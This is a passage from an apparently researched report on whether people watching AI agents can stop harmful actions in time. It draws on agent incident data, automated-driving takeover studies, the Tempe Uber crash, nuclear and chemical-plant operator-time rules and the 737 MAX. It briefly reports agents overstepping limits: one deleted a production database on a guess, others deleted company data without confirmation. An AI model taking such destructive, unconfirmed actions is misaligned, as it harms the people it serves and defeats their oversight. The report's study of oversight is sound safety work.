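| Baude's lecture notes | Not reported | None, he was at lunch | The agent finished | Attention |
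| Antigravity folder (unverified) | Up to 16 minutes | Apparently none | Unclear | Attention |
| Hugging Face | Days | Nobody known to have recognised it | Hugging Face's defences | Visibility at OpenAI, means to stop at Hugging Face |

The last column lists only the first obstacle, and removing it often exposes another. Even with a full minute before the call, the PocketOS watcher would have seen only an identifier in the request. If that watcher had a 90% chance of being quick enough but only a 10% chance of recognising the volume, the chance of prevention would be at most 9%. Naming the production database in the request would have helped, but only if the watcher also had the extra time. In the 48,000-file case, a warning that the script had left the test folder might have been enough without extra time, because the harm was still accumulating.

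Speed was the first obstacle in only one of the five cases. The sample is small and includes only incidents that somebody chose to publicise, and two of the accounts depend on unconfirmed posts by the person affected.

### Larger collections of incidents

Perez tried to answer the question of stopping for a much larger set of incidents, drawn from the AI Incident Database, which collects public reports of harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. The May 2026 snapshot held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 to develop the coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the other 1,400. For each incident, the models recorded whether the AI system was central to the harm, what stopped it, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Where their codes differed, Perez applied a preset procedure and personally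 decided the cases involving agents or physical harm. Perez then excluded incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

In 972 of these cases, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Companies withdrew it in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a halt in 58, and courts did so in 41. Platforms or infrastructure providers cut it off in 34, and a technical cut-off inside the system stopped it in real time in 32.

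None of Perez's categories isolates cases in which a person was watching and pressed stop, so the 80% is not the failure rate of live oversight. Many of the stops were slower decisions by institutions. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day, and the U.S. aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. It is also hard to tell what Perez counts as a stop. Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian is included, but a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots days after one ran into a child is not.

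Whether an incident lacked the power or the technology to stop an AI system depends heavily on the type of system. Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents, a stop was available but nobody used it, and in the other 632 it was possible in principle but unavailable. Of those 632, 506 lacked a legal or institutional power to stop the system and 126 lacked the technology. Much of the large legal share comes from a coding rule that treats deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. Among agentic systems, which Perez defines as pursuing an objective over several steps with limited supervision, more cases lacked the technology (30) than the power (5).

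By the published counts, about 38 of the 120 incidents with agentic systems ended in a stop and 82 didn't. A stop was absent in 35 of those 82, which leaves 47 (57%) in which a stop was available but nobody used it. For all systems, the share of unstopped cases with an available stop was 35%. This suggests that people often fail to pay attention or recognise the problem even where a stop exists. But "available" here means that some actor could have activated the stop, not necessarily in time. The coding can also overlook the person at the controls. Perez records the stop as technically missing in the 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry and killed its driver, although the car had a brake pedal.

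Stops were more common with more autonomous systems, occurring in 18% of incidents with non-agentic tools, 23% with systems that assist a human decision, and 32% with agentic ones. The difference remained when Perez controlled for the type of harm, but Perez leaves open whether it arises because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. The figures are weak evidence about software agents, because Perez's agentic category includes cars and patrolling robots, and two thirds of its incidents involved physical harm. Regulators can suspend a robotaxi company's permit, as California did with Pony.ai in 2021, but coding agents have no such permit. Of the 30 agentic cases that lacked the technology to stop, only six involved software agents.

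Autonomy was among the less reliable classifications, since the two models agreed on it less often than on what stopped the system. They agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Agreement did not guarantee a correct answer either. Perez rechecked 24 cases, chosen for their difficulty, in which both models agreed, and changed the answer in five.

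A database of reported harms also misses cases where someone notices a bad command and stops the agent in time, because there is usually nothing to report. The lists of interventions in studies of web agents have the opposite bias. The true success rate of live watching therefore lies somewhere between the rates these two sources suggest, but they don't narrow it down much.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* is a closer match for software agents. The data-security company studied 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. РИАМО's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report on the study, gives more of the figures. Cyera went through 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and found 344 that concerned companies. It recorded actual damage in 137 of these, and in 65 of those the agent had deleted data. The agents almost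 always had access to a command line or a code repository and didn't ask for confirmation before running dangerous commands. Cyera estimates that mandatory human confirmation of irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases. The company sells software for controlling agents, and its estimate assumes that the person asked to confirm would have spotted the mistake, though at PocketOS that person would have been looking at the identifier 3d2c42fb.

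## How well do people take over from automated driving at short notice?

Incident reports seldom record how long the person in charge took to react. Research on automated driving measures this directly, usually by putting drivers in a simulator and timing how quickly they take back control from the car.

People in automated cars have one of two quite different jobs, and the job changes between level 2 and level 3 of the driving automation scale published by SAE International, an engineering association. At level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and notice unaided when the car gets something wrong. At level 3, the driver may look away until the car issues a takeover request, a signal to resume driving. A safety driver, whom a company pays to sit in a test vehicle, has the level 2 job even if the vehicle is meant to drive itself completely.

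A user who follows an agent's output as it scrolls past has the same job as a level 2 driver, while one who does other work until the agent stops and asks a question is closer to a level 3 driver.

### Ten seconds, then a stop

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out in detail how a level 3 car must hand back control. It covers automated lane keeping on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and UN treaty records list 57 parties to it. The first version limited these systems to 60 km/h, and the January 2023 amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h.

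The driver may do something else but must not fall asleep. Within the last 30 seconds, the car must have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as a blink, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. Unbuckling the seat belt or leaving the seat for more than a second also triggers one.

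When the car nears the end of the stretch it can handle, it keeps driving but displays a picture of hands on a steering wheel, adds a sound or a vibration, and cuts off any film playing on its built-in screen. Within four seconds, the signal must become more insistent and include something the driver can feel. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the request. It switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, in its own lane or, if it can change lanes safely, in a better place such as the hard shoulder. It stays there until somebody moves it manually. After a severe fault, the car may start the manoeuvre at once.

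At 130 km/h a car travels 36.1 metres a second and covers 361 metres in ten seconds. The regulation sets a target of at most 4 metres per second squared for braking during the manoeuvre. At that rate, stopping takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. The car may slow down earlier, but if it doesn't and the driver never responds, it travels more than 500 metres in about 19 seconds between the first signal and the standstill.

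The car's sensors don't need to reach nearly that far. For 130 km/h, the regulation requires them to detect objects 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in just over four seconds. The ten seconds therefore don't help with an obstacle that has just come into range. The car has to brake for it by itself, as hard as necessary, whatever the driver is doing. If the car knows in advance where automated driving has to end, such as at a motorway exit, it has to issue the request early enough to stop before that point if nobody responds.

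But a car can request a takeover only for a problem it has detected. The regulation requires it to recognise every situation in which it needs to hand back control. If it misses one, a driver who is legitimately looking at a screen provides no protection.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest synthesis of the experiments. It covers 129 studies with 520 average takeover times. Each time runs from the takeover request, or from the event on the road that called for action, to the driver's first intervention, which could be braking, steering or pressing a button. In the time condition for agents, takeover time covers noticing, understanding, deciding and acting, and the car's braking distance corresponds to the stop latency.

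Average takeover times vary widely with what the experiment asked drivers to do. In one study, drivers took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign. In another, the car counted down from 60 seconds, and drivers took over after an average of 19.8 seconds.

To find out what affects takeover time, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within each study, compared results across studies, and then combined both in one statistical model. All three methods identified the same factors. Drivers took over sooner in urgent situations, when they weren't holding a device or doing a visual task, when the request came as a sound or vibration rather than only visually, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Age had no consistent effect.

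The effect of practice suggests that takeovers would take longer in ordinary driving. Nearly all the experiments took place in simulators, where participants knew they were being tested and often faced several takeovers in one session. The owner of a level 3 car might go weeks without one.

People also hurry when they have to. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, reviewed 25 earlier studies and noted the time available to drivers alongside the time they took:

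| Time available (seconds) | Average takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 2.05 |
| 6 | 2.69 |
| 7 | 3.04 |

These averages don't prove that three seconds is enough. They come from different experiments with different tasks, and they don't show how many drivers were too late or what drivers did after they took over. Zhang and colleagues summarise two other reviews of how much time drivers need. Radlmayr and Bengler concluded from 11 studies that less than 7 seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver. Walch and colleagues considered 10 seconds adequate, based on 17 studies, but added that the driver's state and the traffic mattered. The 10 seconds in Regulation 157 is consistent with these findings.

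### The slow drivers

Eriksson and Stanton also ran their own experiment. Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* reports that 26 people aged 20 to 52 drove at a simulated 70 mph (113 km/h), sometimes with a distracting second task. At intervals the car asked them to take over, with no emergency on the road. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so. At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres in the shortest time and about 800 in the longest. Drivers were slower when they had a second task, and their times varied more.

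Nobody in this experiment had a reason to rush, so the participant who took 25.7 seconds may not have needed that long. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so. For a designer, though, the length of the delay matters more than the reason for it. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) recommends designing for the whole range of times instead of the average. A Regulation 157 car travelling at 113 km/h would begin to brake after ten seconds and could be stationary after about 18, before the slowest participant took control.

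Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. In 14 studies that reported both the mean and the median, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 12% higher, because a few slow drivers pull it up. They also found that conditions with a longer average had a wider spread. In a later presentation, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that individual times could be much longer than the averages they had analysed, and that collisions occur among the outliers. The nuclear analysts' warning about single figures applies here for the same reason.

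### Fast but poor takeovers

A driver can have a short takeover time and still take over badly, for example by slamming on the brakes in front of a lorry. Martens and Zhang acknowledge that their meta-analysis measured how soon people intervened but not how well. Quality is also harder to compare across studies because researchers have no standard measure for it.

The available evidence suggests that people with less notice take over faster but drive worse. They can have their hands on the wheel before they have worked out what the traffic is doing. Radlmayr and Bengler found that drivers with more time took over later but better. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers who got shorter notice reacted sooner and drove worse. Drivers coming out of automated mode also did worse than a comparison group who had been driving all along, so time pressure doesn't explain all of the difference.

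Regulation 157 partly allows for this. When a driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a request, the car may switch the system off only once it has confirmed that the driver is attentive, for instance by detecting that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. (Steering or braking firmly enough with a hand on the wheel overrides the system without this check.) The check prevents a handover to someone who grabs the wheel while still looking at a phone, but it can't establish whether a driver looking at the road has understood what is happening there.

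### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and a safety driver sat at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the drive from the vehicle's data and video.

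The safety driver did both jobs that evening. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later, which is a good takeover. She soon switched the system back on and then had to notice any failure on her own.

| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Approaches 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down towards her phone |
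| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Classification changes between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle, none predicted to enter the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the lane, plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path, suppresses braking, gives no alert | Looking down |
| 1 | Still suppresses braking | Looks up |
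| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Begins to steer |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software had more than five seconds of sensor data but failed to interpret it correctly. Whenever it changed the object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that the object was moving steadily across the road. Uber's engineers also hadn't designed it to account for people who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber's test vehicles had driven that route about 50,000 times.

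The engineers had deliberately suppressed emergency braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When a situation called for hard braking, the software held back for one second. During that time, the software could check the hazard or the safety driver could take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. If hard braking could still prevent the collision after the delay, the car would brake as hard as its settings allowed. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually.

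The alert therefore came 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a person in a laboratory needs to press a key at a signal they are expecting. An alert at 1.2 seconds, without the suppression, might have reduced the speed at impact. It would still have been too late to stop the car, which needed about 2.1 seconds of braking from that speed.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, street lights lit the road and nothing blocked the view. Two to 4 seconds is little time by the standards of the simulator studies, but drivers in those studies were usually returning from another task, while an attentive driver would already have been watching the road.

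The safety driver was streaming a television programme. During the half hour the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down at the console where her phone was, once for 26.5 seconds. Even if she would have recognised every hazard and reacted quickly enough, she had only about a two-thirds chance of looking at the road at the right moment. She had been on duty for only about 45 minutes and wasn't trying to keep watch, so this wasn't the vigilance decrement seen in long radar watches.

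The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. According to research cited in the report, people are worse at detecting failures in more reliable systems, so improving the automation can make its supervisor less useful. Uber filmed its safety drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had stopped having a second employee ride along.

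A braking system that didn't need the driver would probably have helped more than a better alert. Volvo had built one into the car, but Uber's system switched it off because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes weren't designed to handle commands from both systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver didn't respond, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result could have been worse. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept Volvo's system on. It also phased out the suppression, put a second person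 back in the car and monitored attention in real time.

### Supervised and automated driving in 2025 and 2026

Rules for supervised driving have since relaxed some hands-on requirements. UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance that the United Nations treats as level 2, so the driver still has to supervise. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, describes amendments, since adopted, that let these systems start manoeuvres themselves and let some omit requests to hold the wheel. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of further changes. According to minutes that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces, Norway's representative welcomed the draft's improvements to driver monitoring but warned that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring assistance too close to automated driving. The Tempe crash gives some support to that concern. A driver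 who has nothing to do but is fully responsible for watching is in the same position as the safety driver there, although good monitoring would have caught her looking down.

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) says the manufacturer has to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that the evidence has to cover the entire driving task and come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, with monitoring after the cars go on sale. The manufacturer therefore has to prove the system's own performance and can't offer an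 alert human as a substitute. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as the beginning of a framework that will evolve, not a final validation of the technology.

Courts have held supervising drivers responsible, though not always alone. The Tempe safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami in August 2025 assigned two thirds of the responsibility for a fatal crash to the driver and one third to Tesla. The driver was reaching for a dropped phone, with Tesla's Autopilot on, when his car killed a woman standing beside a parked vehicle. In both cases the driver had failed to watch the road, so neither case is much evidence of how quickly an attentive supervisor can react.

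Some carmakers have pulled back from level 3 systems. According to press reports, Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025, and Mercedes-Benz, which had offered a level 3 system in Germany since 2022, left it out of the revised S-Class in early 2026. The reported reasons were mainly cost and weak demand. These decisions mean that everyday evidence on how drivers respond to takeover requests will stay scarce for a while, but they don't show that drivers responded badly.

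### What carries over to agents

The difference between responding to an alert and spotting a problem unprompted carries over well to overseeing AI agents. In Tempe, the same person took over within three seconds of an alert but missed a hazard she had to find for herself. Agent users have also done better when something prompted them. In the aquarium-pass task, one participant caught a wrong assumption after a question from the system.

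However, a takeover request only works if the person notices it. In cars, sounds and vibrations shortened takeover times compared with purely visual signals, and a silent question in a window hidden behind others is about the weakest request an agent could make. The agent also has to detect that it has a problem before it can ask for help. A takeover request triggered by doubt would not have helped with the PocketOS agent, which went ahead on a guess, or with Uber's software, which repeatedly predicted that the object on the road would stay out of the way.

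Complacency probably carries over from driving to agent oversight too, although the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's experienced users relaxed their approvals, much as drivers relax after a car has performed well, but they also interrupted more often, which a complacent driver wouldn't do.

The comparison between driving and overseeing agents is weakest on recognising the hazard. Drivers can take over in two or three seconds on average only because anyone who looks up and sees a person in the road knows what is wrong and what to do. An agent's harmful step can look like any other line of text, and people in the trace experiments missed many errors even with minutes to look. Takeover times from driving are therefore a lower bound for agents. They might apply to someone who sees a plain warning that the agent is about to delete a customer database, but not to someone who has to work out what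 an identifier refers to.

A driver who takes over has to steer a moving car through traffic within seconds of putting down a magazine. The person watching an agent often has an easier task, because they only need to stop it and can work out the rest later. The poor quality of hurried takeovers is less of a worry in those cases.

Cars and agents also differ in what they can do while they wait for a person. A car can brake partway through a dangerous manoeuvre, and any speed it loses makes the collision less severe. PocketOS's agent could not slow the deletion once it had sent the request. Before sending it, though, the agent had an advantage over a car, because an agent can usually wait between two tool calls for as long as the person needs. A car that asks for help at 130 km/h travels 36 metres every second it waits, so Regulation 157 has to limit the wait.

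## Why do nuclear and chemical plants rely on no operator action in the first minutes?

A reactor, like a car at 130 km/h, needs protection before a person can respond. Its fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction has stopped, and that heat has to be removed while the crew works out what went wrong. Regulation 157 normally gives a driver ten seconds before the car starts to stop itself. European nuclear regulators expect the plant to protect itself from the start, and they don't let its designers count on the crew for roughly the first half hour.

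### The 30-minute rule

*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) sets out the rule for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK's nuclear regulator. For faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes, safety systems should start automatically and work without help. They have to be large enough to do this, so an emergency cooling system, for example, needs enough water that nobody has to start anything by hand early on. The company has to demonstrate this in its safety case, the documented argument that the plant is safe.

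ONR quotes similar guidance from two international bodies. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) says that operators should not need to start a safety system within 30 minutes of the initiating event. If a design needs earlier action, the company must justify it and crews must practise it regularly in a full simulator. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) requires automatic action wherever the response must be prompt and reliable. It gives 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant as examples of the minimum time an analyst might assume.

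WENRA measures the half hour from the event itself, and ONR measures it from when the control room shows that a safety system is needed. For many faults these moments nearly coincide. But if the instruments take ten minutes to reveal a fault, ONR's half hour ends ten minutes later than WENRA's.

Operators may act during the half hour, but only to add protection. They can start a safety system before the automatic signal does, or try to restore one that has failed. They should not be able to switch off or turn down a system that is working correctly while the signal that triggers it persists. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically, and about half the core melted.

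### The timeline from T0 to T4

ONR divides a fault into labelled moments. The times in this example are invented and count from the first indication to the crew.

| Moment | Meaning | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The plant needs a safety system | Just before 0 |
| T1 | The control room shows this to the crew | 0 |
| Tp | The crew has diagnosed the fault and is ready to act | 12 |
| T2 | The safety case may begin to count on manual action | 30 |
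| Tc | The crew has completed the action | 35 |
| T3 | The safety system must have started by now | 40 |
| T4 | The plant is in a safe, stable state | Some time after 40 |

The crew needs five minutes for the task. If it starts at T2, 30 minutes in, it finishes at 35 minutes, five minutes before the limit, so the company may leave the action to people. In practice the crew could start at Tp, 12 minutes in, and finish at 17. ONR treats the 18 minutes between Tp and T2 as a margin in case the crew is slower than estimated.

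Suppose that the fault develops faster and the system must start by 20 minutes. The same crew could still finish at 17 minutes. But the designers can't assume in the safety case that the crew will start before 30 minutes, which puts completion at 35, 15 minutes too late. They therefore have to make the system start automatically or change the plant so that the fault develops more slowly, perhaps with a larger water tank.

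The half hour is a minimum, so if diagnosis takes 45 minutes, T2 moves to 45 minutes. Apart from that minimum, ONR makes the same comparison as the time condition for agents.

### The basis of the rule and its exceptions

The 30-minute figure is a design principle. ONR says it does not come from measurements of operators, and that a measured time would apply only to a particular fault in a particular plant. The principle rests on the premise that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress, many alarms have gone off and they don't yet understand the situation. With more time they can reach a considered decision. ONR also warns that time is never the only influence on how well operators perform, and may not be the main one.

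The rule applies mainly to design basis faults, the ones a plant's designers must plan for. When analysts estimate overall risk, they use their best estimate of how long people take to act instead of the 30-minute minimum. Older plants can't always comply, and ONR considers those case by case. The company has to explain why automation isn't reasonably practicable and show that its crew can respond in time. ONR also accepts that the 30-minute minimum may have little value at simpler facilities, where few things can go wrong.

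In the exception most useful for comparison with agents, ONR might accept that a crane driver reacts to an alarm in much less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already operating the crane, only a few faults are possible, each is obvious, and the right response is always to stop. More generally, ONR looks for an unmistakable signal, little or no decision to make, no competing tasks, a simple action, everything needed within reach, and clear feedback that the action worked.

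### Fixed times and validated times in the United States

American engineers also began with fixed times. The American Nuclear Society (ANS) issued the first edition of its standard ANS-58.8 in 1984. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a 1991 conference paper from General Electric, describes it as a set of simple timing requirements for early design. Designers used these to decide when they could leave a response to operators and when they had to automate it. ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) kept this approach, so a safety analysis could count on an operator only if the plant's design met the specified times.

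*Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions* (Beare, Crowe and colleagues, 1982) had already tested an earlier draft standard. The draft required that operators be given more time before the first manual action in more severe events, and then at least 45 seconds for each separate operation of a control. In the test, 24 groups of operators dealt with up to ten malfunctions on a boiling-water reactor simulator. Most first actions came within the time allowed, but the severity of an event didn't predict how long the operators took.

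The way an event showed itself did seem to affect how quickly operators responded. An alarm signaled damage to a fuel element, which was in the most severe class of events, and groups typically acted within about ten seconds. A gradual loss of vacuum in the condenser was much less serious, but its earliest prominent sign was a falling number on a meter, and most groups took more than two minutes. When a feedwater controller failed, eight groups didn't regain control before the reactor shut itself down. Like the drivers in simulators, these operators expected trouble and were probably quicker than they would be on an ordinary shift.

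The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed 2024) instead covers how to identify actions with a time limit, calculate the time they require, validate that figure and keep track of it. A validated time fits the plant better than a general minimum. But it gives less protection against confusion in the first minutes unless the validation reproduces that confusion, which is hard when the crew knows it is being tested.

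The NRC also considered requiring more automation. Its *Item B-17*, a safety issue it identified in 1978, concerned plants that relied on operators to respond to certain faults. In a 1982 analysis, NRC staff assumed that trained operators would fail once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, and that automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. On those assumptions, automation makes failure 100 times less likely for an early action and 10 times less likely for a later one.

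The staff estimated the cost at $72 million for 143 plants, or about half a million dollars each, and gave the issue medium priority. They conceded that a more detailed analysis could raise or lower the benefit-to-cost ratio by a factor of ten to a hundred. In 2000 the NRC closed the issue without new requirements. It concluded that better training, plant-specific simulators, new emergency procedures and a risk study of every plant had dealt with the concern.

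Older procedures required the crew to identify the accident before choosing the right instructions. The newer, symptom-based ones list the actions to take when a reading crosses a limit, whatever the cause, so operators can act before they finish the diagnosis. These procedures are of some interest for agents because they reduce the time spent understanding the problem, which is usually the largest part of an intervention.

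### How much an alarm response counts for in a chemical plant

Many chemical plants do count on operators, but only to a limited extent. Their engineers use layer of protection analysis, which takes how often something would go wrong and multiplies it by the chance that each independent safeguard fails. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) explains how an operator's response to an alarm qualifies as one of these safeguards. Engineers usually assume that the operator fails one time in ten, which reduces the estimated risk tenfold. If a tank would otherwise overflow once in ten years, a qualifying response lowers the estimate to once in 100 years.

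The calculation starts with the process safety time, the time available before the harm occurs. Bridges and colleagues, who work for a process-safety consultancy, usually allow the operator at most half of it. They also want that half to be longer than five minutes if the operator can respond from the control room, or ten minutes if somebody has to go out into the plant.

Suppose a tank overflows 40 minutes after the alarm. The operator is allowed half that time, or 20 minutes, to respond. If it takes one minute to notice the alarm, ten to decide what to do and four to close a valve, the response takes 15 minutes and qualifies. If the tank overflows after 24 minutes, the operator has only 12, so the plant needs an automatic shut-off or an earlier alarm. When less than 15 minutes is available for a response, Bridges and colleagues don't accept expert judgement alone and ask for a calculation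 or drills.

The ten minutes for deciding is a standard allowance, reduced to five for simple processes with little to diagnose. It goes back to 1983 estimates that a nuclear operator has a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis after ten minutes and a 99% chance after 40. Experts agreed on those figures without much data. Two further restrictions matter for people who use agents. Operators get no credit for catching a problem that their own mistake started, and nobody gets credit for handling a fault so unfamiliar that it needs a fresh diagnosis.

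In drills at three companies, operators completed all 98 tests in time, across 12 kinds of alarm. They took 2.2 to 7 minutes on average and had 10 to 30 minutes available. If the tests were comparable, 98 successes suggest a failure rate below about 3%. But a supervisor handed each operator a card describing the alarm, so the drills didn't test whether operators would notice it.

Companies disagree about how much credit, if any, to give an operator's response to an alarm for reducing risk. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), based on a survey of more than 200 safety practitioners, reports that some companies allow none and others allow a hundredfold reduction. In the UK, the Health and Safety Executive's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* sets a threshold at a tenfold reduction. Above that, the alarm and the operator together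 have to meet the standard for a safety instrumented system, the same category as an automatic shutdown. Bridges and colleagues argue that refusing all credit wastes a useful safeguard, because a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown. They also estimate that, at best, operators fail to diagnose and respond correctly to a critical alarm one time in ten or slightly less often, which makes a hundredfold credit hard to defend.

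### The Human Cognitive Reliability curve

A fixed credit hides how quickly the chance of success changes with time. The Human Cognitive Reliability (HCR) curve, which Hannaman, Spurgin and Lukic developed in 1984, estimates the chance that a crew has not responded when the time runs out:

chance of no response = exp(−(((t / m) − c) / s)^b)

where t is the time available, m is the median response time, and c, s and b are constants from simulator data. The constants depend on whether the crew is using a practised skill, following a rule or reasoning from general knowledge.

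In a standard example, a reactor fails to shut down automatically and the crew has 79 seconds to do it by hand. The median response time is 25 seconds, which the analyst raises by 28% to 32 seconds to account for stress. For a practised skill, c is 0.7, s is 0.407 and b is 1.2. Dividing 79 by 32 gives 2.47, subtracting 0.7 leaves 1.77, and dividing by 0.407 gives 4.35. Raising that to the power of 1.2 gives 5.83, so the probability that the crew fails to respond in time is exp(−5.83), or about 0.003.

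With the same median, the other constants give much worse results:

| Type of behaviour | No response within 79 seconds | No response within 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Practised skill | 0.3% | 24% |
| Following a rule | 6% | 34% |
| Reasoning from general knowledge | 13% | 38% |

Doubling the time available makes failure about eighty times less likely for a practised skill but only three times less likely for reasoning. The curve also measures only whether a crew responds in time, not whether it recognises the problem correctly, so a crew that confidently does the wrong thing within 79 seconds counts as a success.

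*A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model* (Dolby, 1990) compared the model with timings from a full-scale nuclear simulator. The timings agreed with the model's basic framework, but the results depended heavily on which type of behaviour the analyst chose, as the table above suggests. Dolby also questioned the methods for estimating the median response time, particularly when analysts apply simulator measurements to a real plant.

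The Electric Power Research Institute, the American utilities' research body, timed crews on simulators in the 1980s to test and improve the model. Crews took a median of about 16 seconds to shut down a reactor by hand. Isolating a steam generator with a burst tube took about eight minutes, though the median ranged from under four minutes to 17 across tests. Both times are well below 30 minutes, as expected, because the rule allows for crews that perform worse than usual.

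### Four seconds in the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing made nearly the opposite assumption when it designed the 737 MAX airliner. The aircraft had software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to lower the nose when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, the pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within about four seconds.

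The US House transportation committee's *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. MCAS could move the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time, so the stabiliser would have moved about 1.1 degrees after four seconds and the full 2.5 after ten. After the test, Boeing still assumed that pilots would respond promptly. That assumption made the failure look less dangerous, which helped to justify relying on one sensor.

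The final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee on the Lion Air crash of October 2018 describes a crew in much the same condition ONR expects operators to be in just after a fault begins. A faulty sensor set off a stall warning and false airspeed and altitude alerts soon after take-off. The flight-control software MCAS, which the pilots' manual didn't mention, then pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain repeatedly countered this, but the first officer did so less after taking over the controls, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. They switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and landed safely, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit.

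In the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, which killed 157 people, the pilots correctly switched off the stabiliser motor. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser enough by hand.

The MAX also shows that an automatic safeguard that relies on one faulty sensor reading can be worse than a slow person. MCAS created the danger, and the pilots needed to be able to override it. Reactor protection systems normally compare several sensors before they act, and ONR's ban on overriding applies only to a correct safety action.

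### Applying the rule to software agents

Under a strict 30-minute rule, a company could not count on a watcher to prevent any harm that an agent completes within half an hour of the first sign. It therefore could not rely on one in the invented deletion run. In the run with 300 renewal notices, about 180 would go out before the company could assume that anyone would intervene, compared with three for the attentive watcher. The company would have to limit the damage in that first half hour by other means, such as credentials that can't delete storage volumes. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions would easily satisfy the rule, because it gives people two days to intervene instead of seconds.

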